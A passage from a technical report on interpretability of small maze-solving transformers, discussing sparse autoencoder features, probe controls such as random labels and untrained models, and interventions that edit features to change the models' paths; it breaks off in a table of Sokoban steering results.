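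The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a minimal case with two perpendicular directions of length one, $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the specific $w_2$ never occurs without the general $w_1$. The activation is then 0, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability of $w_1$ alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both. If the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, and all dictionary directions have length one, its average value is

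$$\begin{aligned} \text{separate features:} &\quad p_{10} + 2\,p_{11} \\ \text{absorbed:} &\quad p_{10} + \sqrt{2}\,p_{11} \end{aligned}$$

The absorbed version has one feature for $w_1$ alone and another that points along $w_1 + w_2$. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurred in 25% of the examples and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Absorption would cut the penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27, and their SAE learned the absorbed version.

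Absorption produces the same kind of decision tree as a split by context. The stump on the general feature has few false alarms but misses some positives, and a larger tree catches those with a second test in the branch where the general feature is inactive. This second test doesn't mean that the transformer itself treats the cases differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses a split reported in the language model GPT-2 small and identifies no study showing that its parts have distinct causal roles. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to training objectives that measure sparsity one example at a time. It adds a penalty for inconsistent choices of features across examples and reports much less of both, with no loss of reconstruction quality. If this explanation is right, the number of features in a tree can change with the training objective while the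 transformer stays the same.

### Different seeds, different features

The number can change even when two SAEs differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of such SAEs and matched their features as closely as possible. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions. For the language model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

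Agreement between SAEs is probably higher for the maze models, Stan and Terry. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller SAEs, and the SAEs for Stan and Terry have only 2,048 features. Mazes are also far simpler inputs than natural language. Spies and colleagues' second SAE for Stan supports the two-feature result, but they report no such repeat for Terry.

A feature that appears in only some SAEs is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, though their individual directions differed. The SAEs apparently represented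 the same subspace using different axes.

A transformer might represent a connection along a direction *u*, in a plane that also contains a perpendicular direction *v*. If one SAE learns *u* and *v*, a stump on *u* is enough to identify the connection. Another SAE might learn $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, and a tree might need both features to identify the same connection. Both pairs of features span the same plane, so when the number of features varies between SAEs, researchers can compare the planes or larger subspaces that the chosen features span.

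Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. A connection feature, which marks a passage, matters a good deal for reconstructing a semicolon's activation, so it seems more likely to be stable.

Whether two SAEs agree also depends on what one compares. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that two features can have the same direction without ever being active together, or be active together in perfect proportion with perpendicular directions. A third option is to compare their effects on the model's output. For a clean split, in which every part keeps the direction of the original feature, the similarity in activation between the original and part *i* is

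$$\rho_i = \sqrt{m_i / m}$$

where $m_i/m$ is that part's share of the total squared activation. If the invented split into 3,000 and 2,000 positives had equal strengths throughout, the similarities would be 0.77 and 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, a comparison of directions would match both parts to the original feature, but a comparison of activations would match only the larger.

### Does Stan need feature 1422?

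A connection's own feature is almost always inactive at other connections' semicolons. If it is also active at all of its own connection's semicolons, and all the negative examples are semicolons, a stump that splits on this feature classifies almost every example correctly. Feature 1422 could then enter the tree only by correcting the few exceptions, and only if its strength varied between semicolons.

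A hypothetical example shows how small this role would be. If Stan's specific feature were zero on 200 of 5,000 positives and on all the negatives, the stump would classify 98% of the examples correctly. If feature 1422 then separated those 200 positives from the negatives, it would have about 8% of the importance. The effective number of features would be 1.3, so calling this a two-feature code would be an exaggeration.

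Taking negatives from other kinds of token would not by itself change this conclusion. Feature 1422 could rule out tokens that are not semicolons, but the tree would need it for that only if the connection's feature were active on some of them. The tree would then contain a real conjunction, but feature 1422 would indicate only that the token is a semicolon.

The strength of feature 1422 may well vary, though Spies and colleagues note that its strongest examples show a less obvious trend than those of the specific features. Variation with position alone would not help a tree tell connections apart, because the list is in random order. The strength is useful only if it varies with the connection, or if position affects how reliable the specific feature is.

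Absorption could produce this kind of variation, although Spies and colleagues do not propose it. A connection's feature is active only at a semicolon, so "semicolon" is the general case and each connection is a specific one, which is the hierarchy that leads to absorption. In partial absorption, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) measures in language-model SAEs, the general feature stays active but is weaker when the specific one is active. If some connection features absorbed more of the semicolon direction than others, feature 1422 would be weaker at their semicolons.

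Spies and colleagues' comparison with the attention heads hints at this. The SAE's directions best matched the heads' vectors when the researchers replaced each specific direction *d* with $d - 0.6\,g$, where *g* is the general direction. If *d* and *g* have length one and the heads' vectors are perpendicular to *g*, the best coefficient removes the part of *d* that lies along *g*. The specific directions would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with *g*, so they would already contain much of it, as absorption predicts. Under the same assumptions, removing that part can raise a direction's similarity with a head's vector from 0.8 to 1.0, but it cannot make an unrelated direction match, so the agreement with the heads is not just a product of the fitting.

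The overlap may have a simpler explanation. The heads' vectors include only what the heads copy from the two cells, but the residual stream at a semicolon also contains the semicolon's own token vector, which is always the same. An SAE could put some of that constant vector into each specific direction and the rest into feature 1422. The −0.6 would then correct for what the calculation left out.

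The difference between Stan and Terry may lie partly in their SAEs. Every semicolon in the list follows exactly one connection, so an SAE could put the whole constant part into the specific features and have no general feature, which would give Terry's pattern. If it put only some of the constant part there, the result would be Stan's pattern. The second SAE makes it less likely that Stan's pattern is an accident of the random seed, but it cannot show whether Stan's connections themselves need a two-part code.

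The interventions on Stan don't settle the matter either, because they activated the specific features at semicolons, where feature 1422 was presumably active already. Four checks would be more decisive:

1. Refit the trees for both models with only semicolons as negatives, taken from the same list positions as the positives and sharing one cell with the target. If the specific feature alone then matches the accuracy of the two-feature tree, Stan does not need feature 1422 to identify a connection.
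2. Delete feature 1422 and refit, recording the errors on positives and negatives separately. More false alarms would indicate a conjunction, and more misses would indicate that feature 1422 had been covering for gaps in the specific feature.
3. Plot the strength of feature 1422 against list position and against the connection just listed. The conjecture about position information predicts a clear relation with position. Partial absorption predicts differences between connections at the same position.
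4. Train several SAEs of different sizes, with different seeds, on both models, and report the effective number of features for each. If Stan needs two features and Terry one in nearly all of them, the difference probably comes from the transformers, though not necessarily from their position encodings.

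## Controls: what high and low probe accuracy can hide

A tree that scores 98% with one feature may have found something the model learned, but it may also have memorised its labels or picked up information that any network would pass along from the text. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model can represent a fact in a form the probe cannot express, or under a label the researcher did not try.

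### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

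| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost equally on the real task, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

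In a maze, a connection can take the place of the word. A researcher would randomly label 30 of the 60 possible connections in a 6×6 grid "yes" and the other 30 "no", and use the same labels in every maze. Each semicolon would get the label of the connection listed just before it, and the researcher would train the same kind of tree to predict that label from the same features.

Suppose that each connection has its own feature, as in Terry, and that all connections are equally common. A stump can pick out one "yes" connection and answer "no" for the rest, which is right for 31 of the 60. Each further level of the tree picks out one more, so at depth *d* the accuracy is

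$$\frac{30 + d}{60}$$

This gives 52% accuracy for a stump and 58% for a tree of depth five. A stump that identifies a real connection with 98% accuracy would therefore have a selectivity of about 46 points.

A tree this small passes the control easily. The control is more useful when many connections share the target property, such as being vertical. A tree with no depth limit could score 100% on that property by testing for each vertical connection in turn, but it could score 100% on the 30 random connections in the same way. Its accuracy would therefore not be evidence that the model groups connections by direction.

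Random labels can also show whether a probe depends on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control. The same control would suit Stan, whose residual stream contains position information, if labels were shuffled among semicolons at the same place in the list.

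Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels, but a vector that identifies a word also lets a probe look up any label attached to that word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although another of its tests had suggested that the probe was selective. The vectors at semicolons identify connections, so we should expect some success on the maze control.

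High selectivity doesn't show that a sequence model has learned to represent connectivity or adjacency, because a selective probe could perform just as well on an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion here.

### Untrained models and raw tokens

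A network with random weights still mixes its inputs and passes them on. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from this mixing and passing on of inputs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this control on a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any line of opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The model, Othello-GPT, receives only the list of squares played. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates across the eight layers of the model trained on random legal games.

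| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

The linear probe has an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty", but a linear probe on the untrained model achieves most of the same improvement. Only the nonlinear probe provides clear evidence that training added information about the board.

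Part of the explanation is that empty squares are easy to identify from the moves. A square is occupied once its token has appeared, even if its disc later changes colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the trained model for whether each square was empty or occupied. The probe's accuracy rose from 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads to 98.9% immediately after them.

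A probe can also beat chance on an untrained maze model. Suppose the model spreads its attention evenly, so the path marker receives an average of the earlier tokens. Leaving aside the extra mentions of the origin and target, that average shows how many passages each cell has, but not where they lead. Of the 192 loop-free 3×3 mazes, 80 give the corner (0,0) two passages and 112 give it one. A probe for the connection from (0,0) to (0,1) could answer "present" when the corner has two passages and "absent" otherwise. It would be right on 80 of the 136 mazes with the connection and all 56 without it, which is 79% on balanced data.

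Ivanitskiy and colleagues report no probes on an untrained maze model, but the poor solvers in their sweep are a partial substitute. Probes on those models reach at most 80% accuracy, well below the scores on the strong solvers, which suggests that the better maps depend on successful training. It is unknown how much of that 80% depends on training at all.

A related control gives the probe the input tokens instead of activations. For the pair (2,2) and (2,3), a depth-two tree can classify every example correctly by testing whether the latest entry contains each cell. A stump can test for only one of the cells, so it scores 75% if every negative example shares a cell with the pair.

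This comparison makes Terry's single features stronger evidence than any result that needs two tests. A stump that scores 98% on an activation feature beats the best stump on the tokens, so the model must have combined the two cells. A perfect depth-two tree on activation features only matches what two tests on the tokens can do. It would still show that the model had moved information to the semicolon, because the semicolon token is the same after every connection, but the model might have left the two cells there as separate features.

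### Interpretable features in random transformers

An SAE can also find sensible-looking features in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. To score each feature, they had a large language model read examples that activated it, write an explanation, and use that explanation to judge which marked tokens in other examples actually activated the feature.

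In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised weights overlapped, but in the smallest models, features from the trained networks scored noticeably better. A further control, which gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, scored near chance, so the method did not give everything a high score.

Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues propose that random networks largely preserve, or perhaps amplify, the sparse structure already present in text, and that the SAE then recovers this structure.

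Stan's general semicolon feature, number 1422, is the sort of feature one would expect from a random transformer, because all semicolons start from the same token vector and an SAE could learn a semicolon direction even if the transformer were untrained. A feature for one particular connection is more impressive, because it has to be active after both of its cells and inactive after pairs that include only one of them. Random attention would rarely isolate the latest two cells in a long list, though it might near the start, where there is little else to attend to.

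The result for language models may not fully carry over to mazes. Stan and Terry have about 19 million parameters each, fewer than the smallest model in the study. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The direct test is to train an SAE on an untrained Stan or Terry, fit the same trees, and count how many connections have their own feature.

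### Black and white, mine and yours

After their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Their nonlinear probes supported this, recovering the board with error rates of only 1.7–4.6% from the fourth layer on. The untrained control showed that the probe was not computing the board itself from traces of the moves.

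The choice of labels had kept probe accuracy low. Linear probes had reached about 75% with the labels "black" and "white". When Nanda and colleagues replaced these with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6%.

The size of the gap follows from the relation between the two sets of labels. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is

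$$c = t \times m$$

A linear probe can add *t* and *m* but cannot multiply them. If the activations contain each as a separate direction, and the two are independent and evenly balanced, then neither direction alone helps with the colour. The best the probe can do is recognise the empty squares, which are 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest:

$$0.53 + \frac{0.47}{2} \approx 77\%$$

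Linear probes reached scores close to this. They had apparently detected little besides emptiness, which is nearly readable from the input.

A decision tree could also have made the mistake, because the product of *t* and *m* is an exclusive-or, which greedy fitting can miss.

Other studies have confirmed that the choice of labels affects probe accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and got about 75% with colour labels and up to 99.5% with relative labels. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used a smaller transformer and a 6×6 board. The best linear probes scored 75.5% with colour labels and 98.0% with relative labels. Nonlinear probes improved on the linear ones by at most half a percentage point, so there was no longer any sign of a hidden nonlinear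 code.

Researchers should try different labels before concluding that a model lacks a fact. In a maze, "a passage joins (1,1) and (2,1)" is an absolute label, but during path generation the model might instead represent relative facts, such as whether a passage leads down from the path's current cell or whether one leads to an unvisited cell. These are plausible candidates for what Ivanitskiy and colleagues' weaker model, hallway, represents. It had no clear linear map of the walls but did have a head that followed open passages.

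The final score should come from mazes that were not used to choose the label or the tree depth. A nonlinear probe can indicate whether the search is worthwhile. If it succeeds on the trained model and fails on the untrained one, while a linear probe fails on both, the label is probably a combination of simpler facts.

### Solving mazes without a decodable map

A model's performance does not reliably predict what a probe will find. In the sweep by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the strongest model, jirpy, also had the highest probe accuracy, but the probes could not recover a linear map from some other good solvers.

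Those good solvers may have stored the connections nonlinearly or at other positions, or they may have looked up each step in the text. The sweep cannot distinguish these possibilities, but it undermines inferring that a model has a linear map at the path marker because it solves mazes, or that it solves mazes poorly because a probe fails.

Othello-GPT shows a similar separation within a single model. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Slightly relaxing the requirement for a perfect board gave similar results. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal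 moves, so the model may have a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board.

A probe can also recover information that the model does not use. Hazineh and colleagues trained an Othello model with one layer and one attention head. It chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it, but the model did not appear to use that information to choose its next move.

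### Changing the format of the maze

With large commercial language models, researchers often have only the output to work with. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* gave four models from 2025 the same mazes in two text formats, a list of connections and a grid of characters that marks walls and open spaces. There were 50 mazes of each size. On 5×5 mazes, with a prompt that asked the models to reason step by step, the shares of correct paths were:

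| Model | Connection list | Character grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% |

Gemini's gap was even wider on 7×7 mazes, where it solved 80% from the list and 16% from the grid. But the list's advantage depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, Gemini solved 8% of the 5×5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid. For GPT-5-mini, the difference between formats in the table is a single maze.

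The study concludes that these models do not develop robust spatial world models. Their ability to solve a maze depends heavily on how the maze is written. This is evidence against a map that they build equally well from any description and use reliably, but it does not rule out an internal map altogether. A model could fail on the grid because it misreads the characters or converts them into the wrong coordinates, before it uses any knowledge of the maze. The researchers also note that a model might encode the structure but fail to use it consistently.

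Success is just as hard to interpret. In another of the study's tasks, which involved comparing distances within a maze, Gemini wrote out each step of a breadth-first search, an algorithm that visits cells in order of their distance from the start. A model that does this can keep the state of the search in its own text, so it may need to represent little more than the current step internally.

To test the effect of format more directly, a researcher could train a probe to detect a connection using activations from connection lists, then apply it unchanged to activations from character grids of the same mazes. Accurate predictions on the grids would be evidence of a shared representation. A failure would be informative only if a new probe trained on the grid activations could detect the connection.

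### From single connections to a whole maze

A model can get individual facts right without having a consistent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. On the usual tests, nearly all predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection 91–99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained model.

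Valid next steps can be weak evidence that a model represents the structure of its world. The same study illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

The study therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any sequence of turns that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. Each model's score was the share of such pairs for which it did so, and a perfect model would score 1. The transformer trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and the one trained on noisy variants of them scored 0.05. The one trained on random walks scored only 0.50,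 even though its intersection probe was 99% accurate.

A street map reconstructed from that model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations. Random errors could not explain this result, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real city.

This test measures the behaviour of the whole system, though, and a model with a good map can still behave inconsistently if it loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues later attributed most of a taxi model's illegal moves to such errors. Not every model does badly on the test. An Othello transformer trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different when they led to the same board.

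A model's map may also be accurate only where accuracy affects the output. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned pretrained Othello models to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. Similarly, a maze model could misplace a passage off the route and still solve the maze.

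The matching check for probes is to rebuild each maze from their answers and count exact matches. A 6×6 maze has 60 possible connections, and the share of perfect mazes depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Accuracy per connection | No maze has two errors, if possible | Errors are independent | All errors fall in the same mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 55% | 99% |
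| 99.9% | 94% | 94% | 99.9% |

An average accuracy of 99% can therefore mean that the probe decodes anywhere from 40% to 99% of mazes without error. A share well above the 55% expected from independent errors would suggest that the model represents most mazes correctly and fails badly on a few. Researchers can then check whether the model also fails to solve those mazes.

It is also useful to check whether wrong reconstructions are valid mazes. A fully connected maze without loops has a fixed number of passages, so a single error, which adds or removes one passage, never produces another valid maze. If many wrong reconstructions are still valid, random probe errors are an unlikely cause, and the model may be representing a coherent but incorrect maze. Another useful measure is how many errors would change the route from the origin to the target.

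Rebuilding a maze from the semicolons is more demanding, because every tree runs at every semicolon. A 6×6 maze has 35 connections and 25 walls between neighbours. If each tree wrongly answers "present" at 1% of the semicolons, independently, the probability that a given wall turns into a passage somewhere in the list is

$$1 - 0.99^{35} \approx 30\%$$

The rebuilt maze would contain about seven false passages. Spies and colleagues found that a connection's feature is almost always exactly zero at other semicolons. This suggests that their trees could do far better, but only a count of complete mazes would confirm it.

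### When to withdraw a claim

Each claim below needs its own control, and passing one does not make up for failing another.

| Claim | Control | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The model groups connections by a shared property, such as direction. | Fit the same tree to fixed random labels for the connections. | The tree learns the random labels about as well. |
| The probe detects more than list position. | Shuffle the labels among semicolons at the same position. | Accuracy hardly falls. |
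| Training produced the representation. | Repeat the probe on an untrained copy of the model. | The untrained copy gives similar accuracy. |
| The SAE's features reflect what the model learned. | Train an SAE on the untrained copy and fit the same trees. | Equally good connection features appear. |
| The model has combined the two cells of a connection. | Fit a tree of the same size to the input tokens. | The tokens alone do as well. |
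| The probe reads this connection and does not infer it from others. | Test on balanced mazes with independently sampled connections. | Accuracy falls to that of guessing while the model still solves the mazes. |
| The model does not represent the fact. | Try relative labels, a nonlinear probe, and other positions and layers. | Any of these succeeds on the trained model and fails on the untrained one. |
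| The representation is the same in every input format. | Train the probe on one format and test it on another. | The old probe fails where a newly trained one succeeds. |
| The activations contain an accurate map of the whole maze. | Rebuild complete mazes and count exact matches. | Few mazes are completely correct, even if the average accuracy per connection is high. |

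## Changing the feature to see whether the model uses it

A decision tree can show that feature 250 marks a particular passage in Terry's activations, but Terry might never use that feature when it produces a path. To find out, Spies and colleagues changed features while the models ran and checked whether the paths changed to match. For one connection, the procedure is:

1. Run the transformer on the prompt and encode the residual stream after the first layer with the SAE.
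2. At every semicolon, set the connection's feature to the highest value observed in a small sample of mazes (to add the passage) or to zero (to remove it).
3. Decode the edited features and put the result in place of the original activations.
4. Let the remaining five layers run, and generate the path as usual with the edit still in place.
5. Check whether the path is correct for the altered maze.

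If the connection's feature is number *j* and its new strength is *v*, the edited vector is

$$x' = b + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\, d_i + v\, d_j = \hat{x} + (v - f_j)\, d_j$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction. Apart from the reconstruction error, the edit therefore moves each activation along a single direction.

To add a connection, the edit has to cover other connections' semicolons, because an absent connection has no semicolon of its own. For removals, Spies and colleagues found that zeroing the feature everywhere had nearly the same effect as zeroing it only at its own connection's semicolon, since it was almost always zero elsewhere.

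Feature 250 marks a passage between (1,2) and (1,3). Their published example adds that passage to a maze that has a wall there. They first gave Terry the unedited reconstruction, and Terry's path stayed the same. When they also switched on feature 250, the path changed to fit a maze with the extra passage, even though the prompt didn't list that connection.

### The reconstruction check

The unedited run is necessary because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and the missing part could change the path by itself. Spies and colleagues also measured the average prediction error per token with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero:

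| Activations after the first layer | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| SAE reconstruction | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Zero | 8.52 | 8.61 |

The reconstructions left both errors unchanged to two decimal places. This is good evidence for Stan's SAE, because zeroing the activations raised Stan's error by 36%. Zeroing raised Terry's error by only 4%, so a much worse SAE might also have left it unchanged.

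If zeroing replaced the whole residual stream, every position would hold the same vector, and Terry would make the same prediction everywhere. Such a model could not solve a maze, yet its error is close to normal. If the reported errors are cross-entropies (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token), a model that gave each of its roughly 60 tokens the same probability would score ln 60, or about 4.1. Terry and Stan both do worse than that, although they solve over 94% of mazes. The average probably includes many tokens that they predict very badly, such as the entries of the shuffled list, which would explain why zeroing changes it so little. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their model jirpy only on the tokens of the path, and such training does not reward predicting the list well.

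The error on path tokens alone and the share of mazes Terry solves with the reconstruction in place would both be better checks.

### Edits that change the route

An edit tests the model only if it changes the correct path. In the 3×3 example from the start of the report, opening a passage between (0,1) and (0,2) shortens the route for 7 of the 36 pairs of endpoints. Another 6 pairs gain a second route of equal length, and the other 23 are unaffected. A model that ignored the edit would still follow a shortest path for 29 of the 36 pairs, or 81%.

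Spies and colleagues count an intervention as accurate if the model's moves fit the altered maze, but they do not explain how they chose the endpoints. They probably focused on mazes where the route changed, since Stan's success rate for additions was only 35%. If they had not, a rate that low would mean that the edits often damaged paths that should have stayed the same.

It is useful to record whether the model takes the new route, keeps the old one or does neither. Keeping the old route suggests that the edit had no effect, while producing an invalid path suggests that the edit disrupted the model.

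### Adding and removing passages

Spies and colleagues ran 200 examples for each connection feature and counted only those where the model's original path was correct. Adding passages worked better than removing them. They suggest the transformer may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on their absence. This would fit the text format, which lists only passages.

The asymmetry rests on Terry, because Stan's removal tests failed for an unrelated reason. It may also come partly from the design, since the additions were much larger edits. A full 5×5 maze has 24 semicolons, and a real passage activates its feature at one of them. An added passage activates its feature at all 24. If a later attention head averages over the semicolons, and the feature's usual strength is *f*, the two edits change the head's input by

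$$\text{removing: } -\frac{f}{24} \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } +\frac{24f}{24} = +f$$

The difference would be smaller for a head that attends selectively to the semicolons where the feature is active, because it would give nearly all its attention to a single real passage. Adding the feature at one randomly chosen semicolon would show how much the repetition matters.

Removing the feature also leaves the tokens for the two cells in the list, so a later layer could pair them again without using the semicolon.

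The researchers repeated the additions with a fixed strength of 10 for every feature. This was mostly less effective, which suggests that the models are sensitive to a feature's size. The same strength can be a very different edit in the two models. In the examples they show for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the feature's highest value is about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice the highest value shown for Terry but within the range shown for Stan.

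### Why Stan's removals are uninformative

In a maze without loops, removing a passage either leaves the route unchanged or cuts off the target. A useful removal test therefore needs a prompt with an extra passage, which the edit then removes. The extra passage makes the prompt's list longer, which Terry could handle, but Stan fails on lists longer than those in its training data.

All of Stan's removals failed because Stan could not solve the mazes in the first place. The study counts only cases where the original path was correct, so there was nothing to score. The result is better treated as missing data than as a success rate of zero.

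Swapping one connection for another would avoid the long list. In the 3×3 example, a researcher could go to the semicolon after (1,2) ↔ (2,2), set that connection's feature to zero, and activate the feature for (0,1) and (0,2). The altered maze still has eight passages and no loops, but the route from (0,0) to (0,2) shrinks from six steps to two. The researcher could also give Stan the altered maze as text and check that Stan solves it, which would show how well a perfect edit could do.

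Adding connections to Stan is more informative. Spies and colleagues activated only the connection-specific features, at semicolons that belonged to other connections, and the edit worked in 35% of cases. Adding the same connection as text to a full-length list would have made Stan fail. So Stan's later layers can sometimes use one more connection than it can handle as text. This suggests that the learned position encoding is the obstacle, since the edit adds a connection without adding positions.

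The success is also surprising because each edited semicolon then marked two connections at once, a combination that training never produced.

### From attention heads to features

The interventions test whether a feature affects the path. Another experiment tested whether the first-layer attention heads affect the feature. For each connection, Spies and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time at the connection's semicolon with that head's average output from mazes without the connection. They did this over 500 examples and measured how much it changed the features chosen by the decision trees.

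Replacing a head's output measures that head's effect on the feature after the MLP has run. This complements their comparison of the heads' directions with the SAE's, because two directions can differ somewhat even if one helps produce the other, and the MLP changes the vector between the heads and the SAE.

In Stan, the results clearly matched the attention patterns. Heads that read mainly even cells or mainly odd cells affected the connection features in the corresponding parts of the grid. In Terry, replacing heads also had noticeable effects, but there was no clear pattern, so it is hard to say what each head contributes to a given connection.

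The study scales each head's effects so that its largest is 100%. This shows clearly where in the grid a head matters most, but it can make a weak head look as important as a strong one. The experiment also measures only the heads' effect on the feature, not on the path. To test the whole chain from heads to path, a researcher could replace the outputs of Stan's three heads at one semicolon and see whether the path then avoids that passage.

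### Why edits along probe directions failed in mazes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues' 2023 paper reports no interventions and leaves them to future work. Spies and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, later wrote that it had been difficult to intervene on the features the earlier study's linear probes identified. They attribute this difficulty to the kind of two-part code they found in Stan.

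A small calculation shows how an edit along a probe direction could disturb the general semicolon feature as well. Let *d* be the direction of a connection's own feature and *g* that of the semicolon feature, both with length one, and let their cosine similarity be *c*. If the semicolon feature's strength varies independently of the connection, a good probe should ignore it, so its direction *w* must be perpendicular to *g*:

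$$w \propto d - c\,g$$

So although the probe's direction *w* is good for reading the connection, adding it to an activation strengthens the connection's feature and also weakens the semicolon feature by *c* times as much. For Stan, *c* could be around 0.6, judging from the correction the researchers needed when comparing the SAE with the heads.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An SAE edit also moves the activation along a single direction, and it worked in 35% of cases in Stan. A two-part code therefore doesn't prevent single-direction edits from working, although the choice of direction may matter. More importantly, Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed activations at the path marker in other models, whereas the two-feature code appeared at Stan's semicolons. The model might use the map at the path marker only for the first step, or not at all, and look up later steps in the connection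 list. An edit at the marker would then have little effect, whatever its direction.

Probe directions can work well in other systems. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent is a recurrent network whose internal state has a vector of 32 numbers for each square of the board. Linear probes on these vectors predicted which direction the agent would next enter a square from, or which direction it would next push a box off the square.

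The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
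|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
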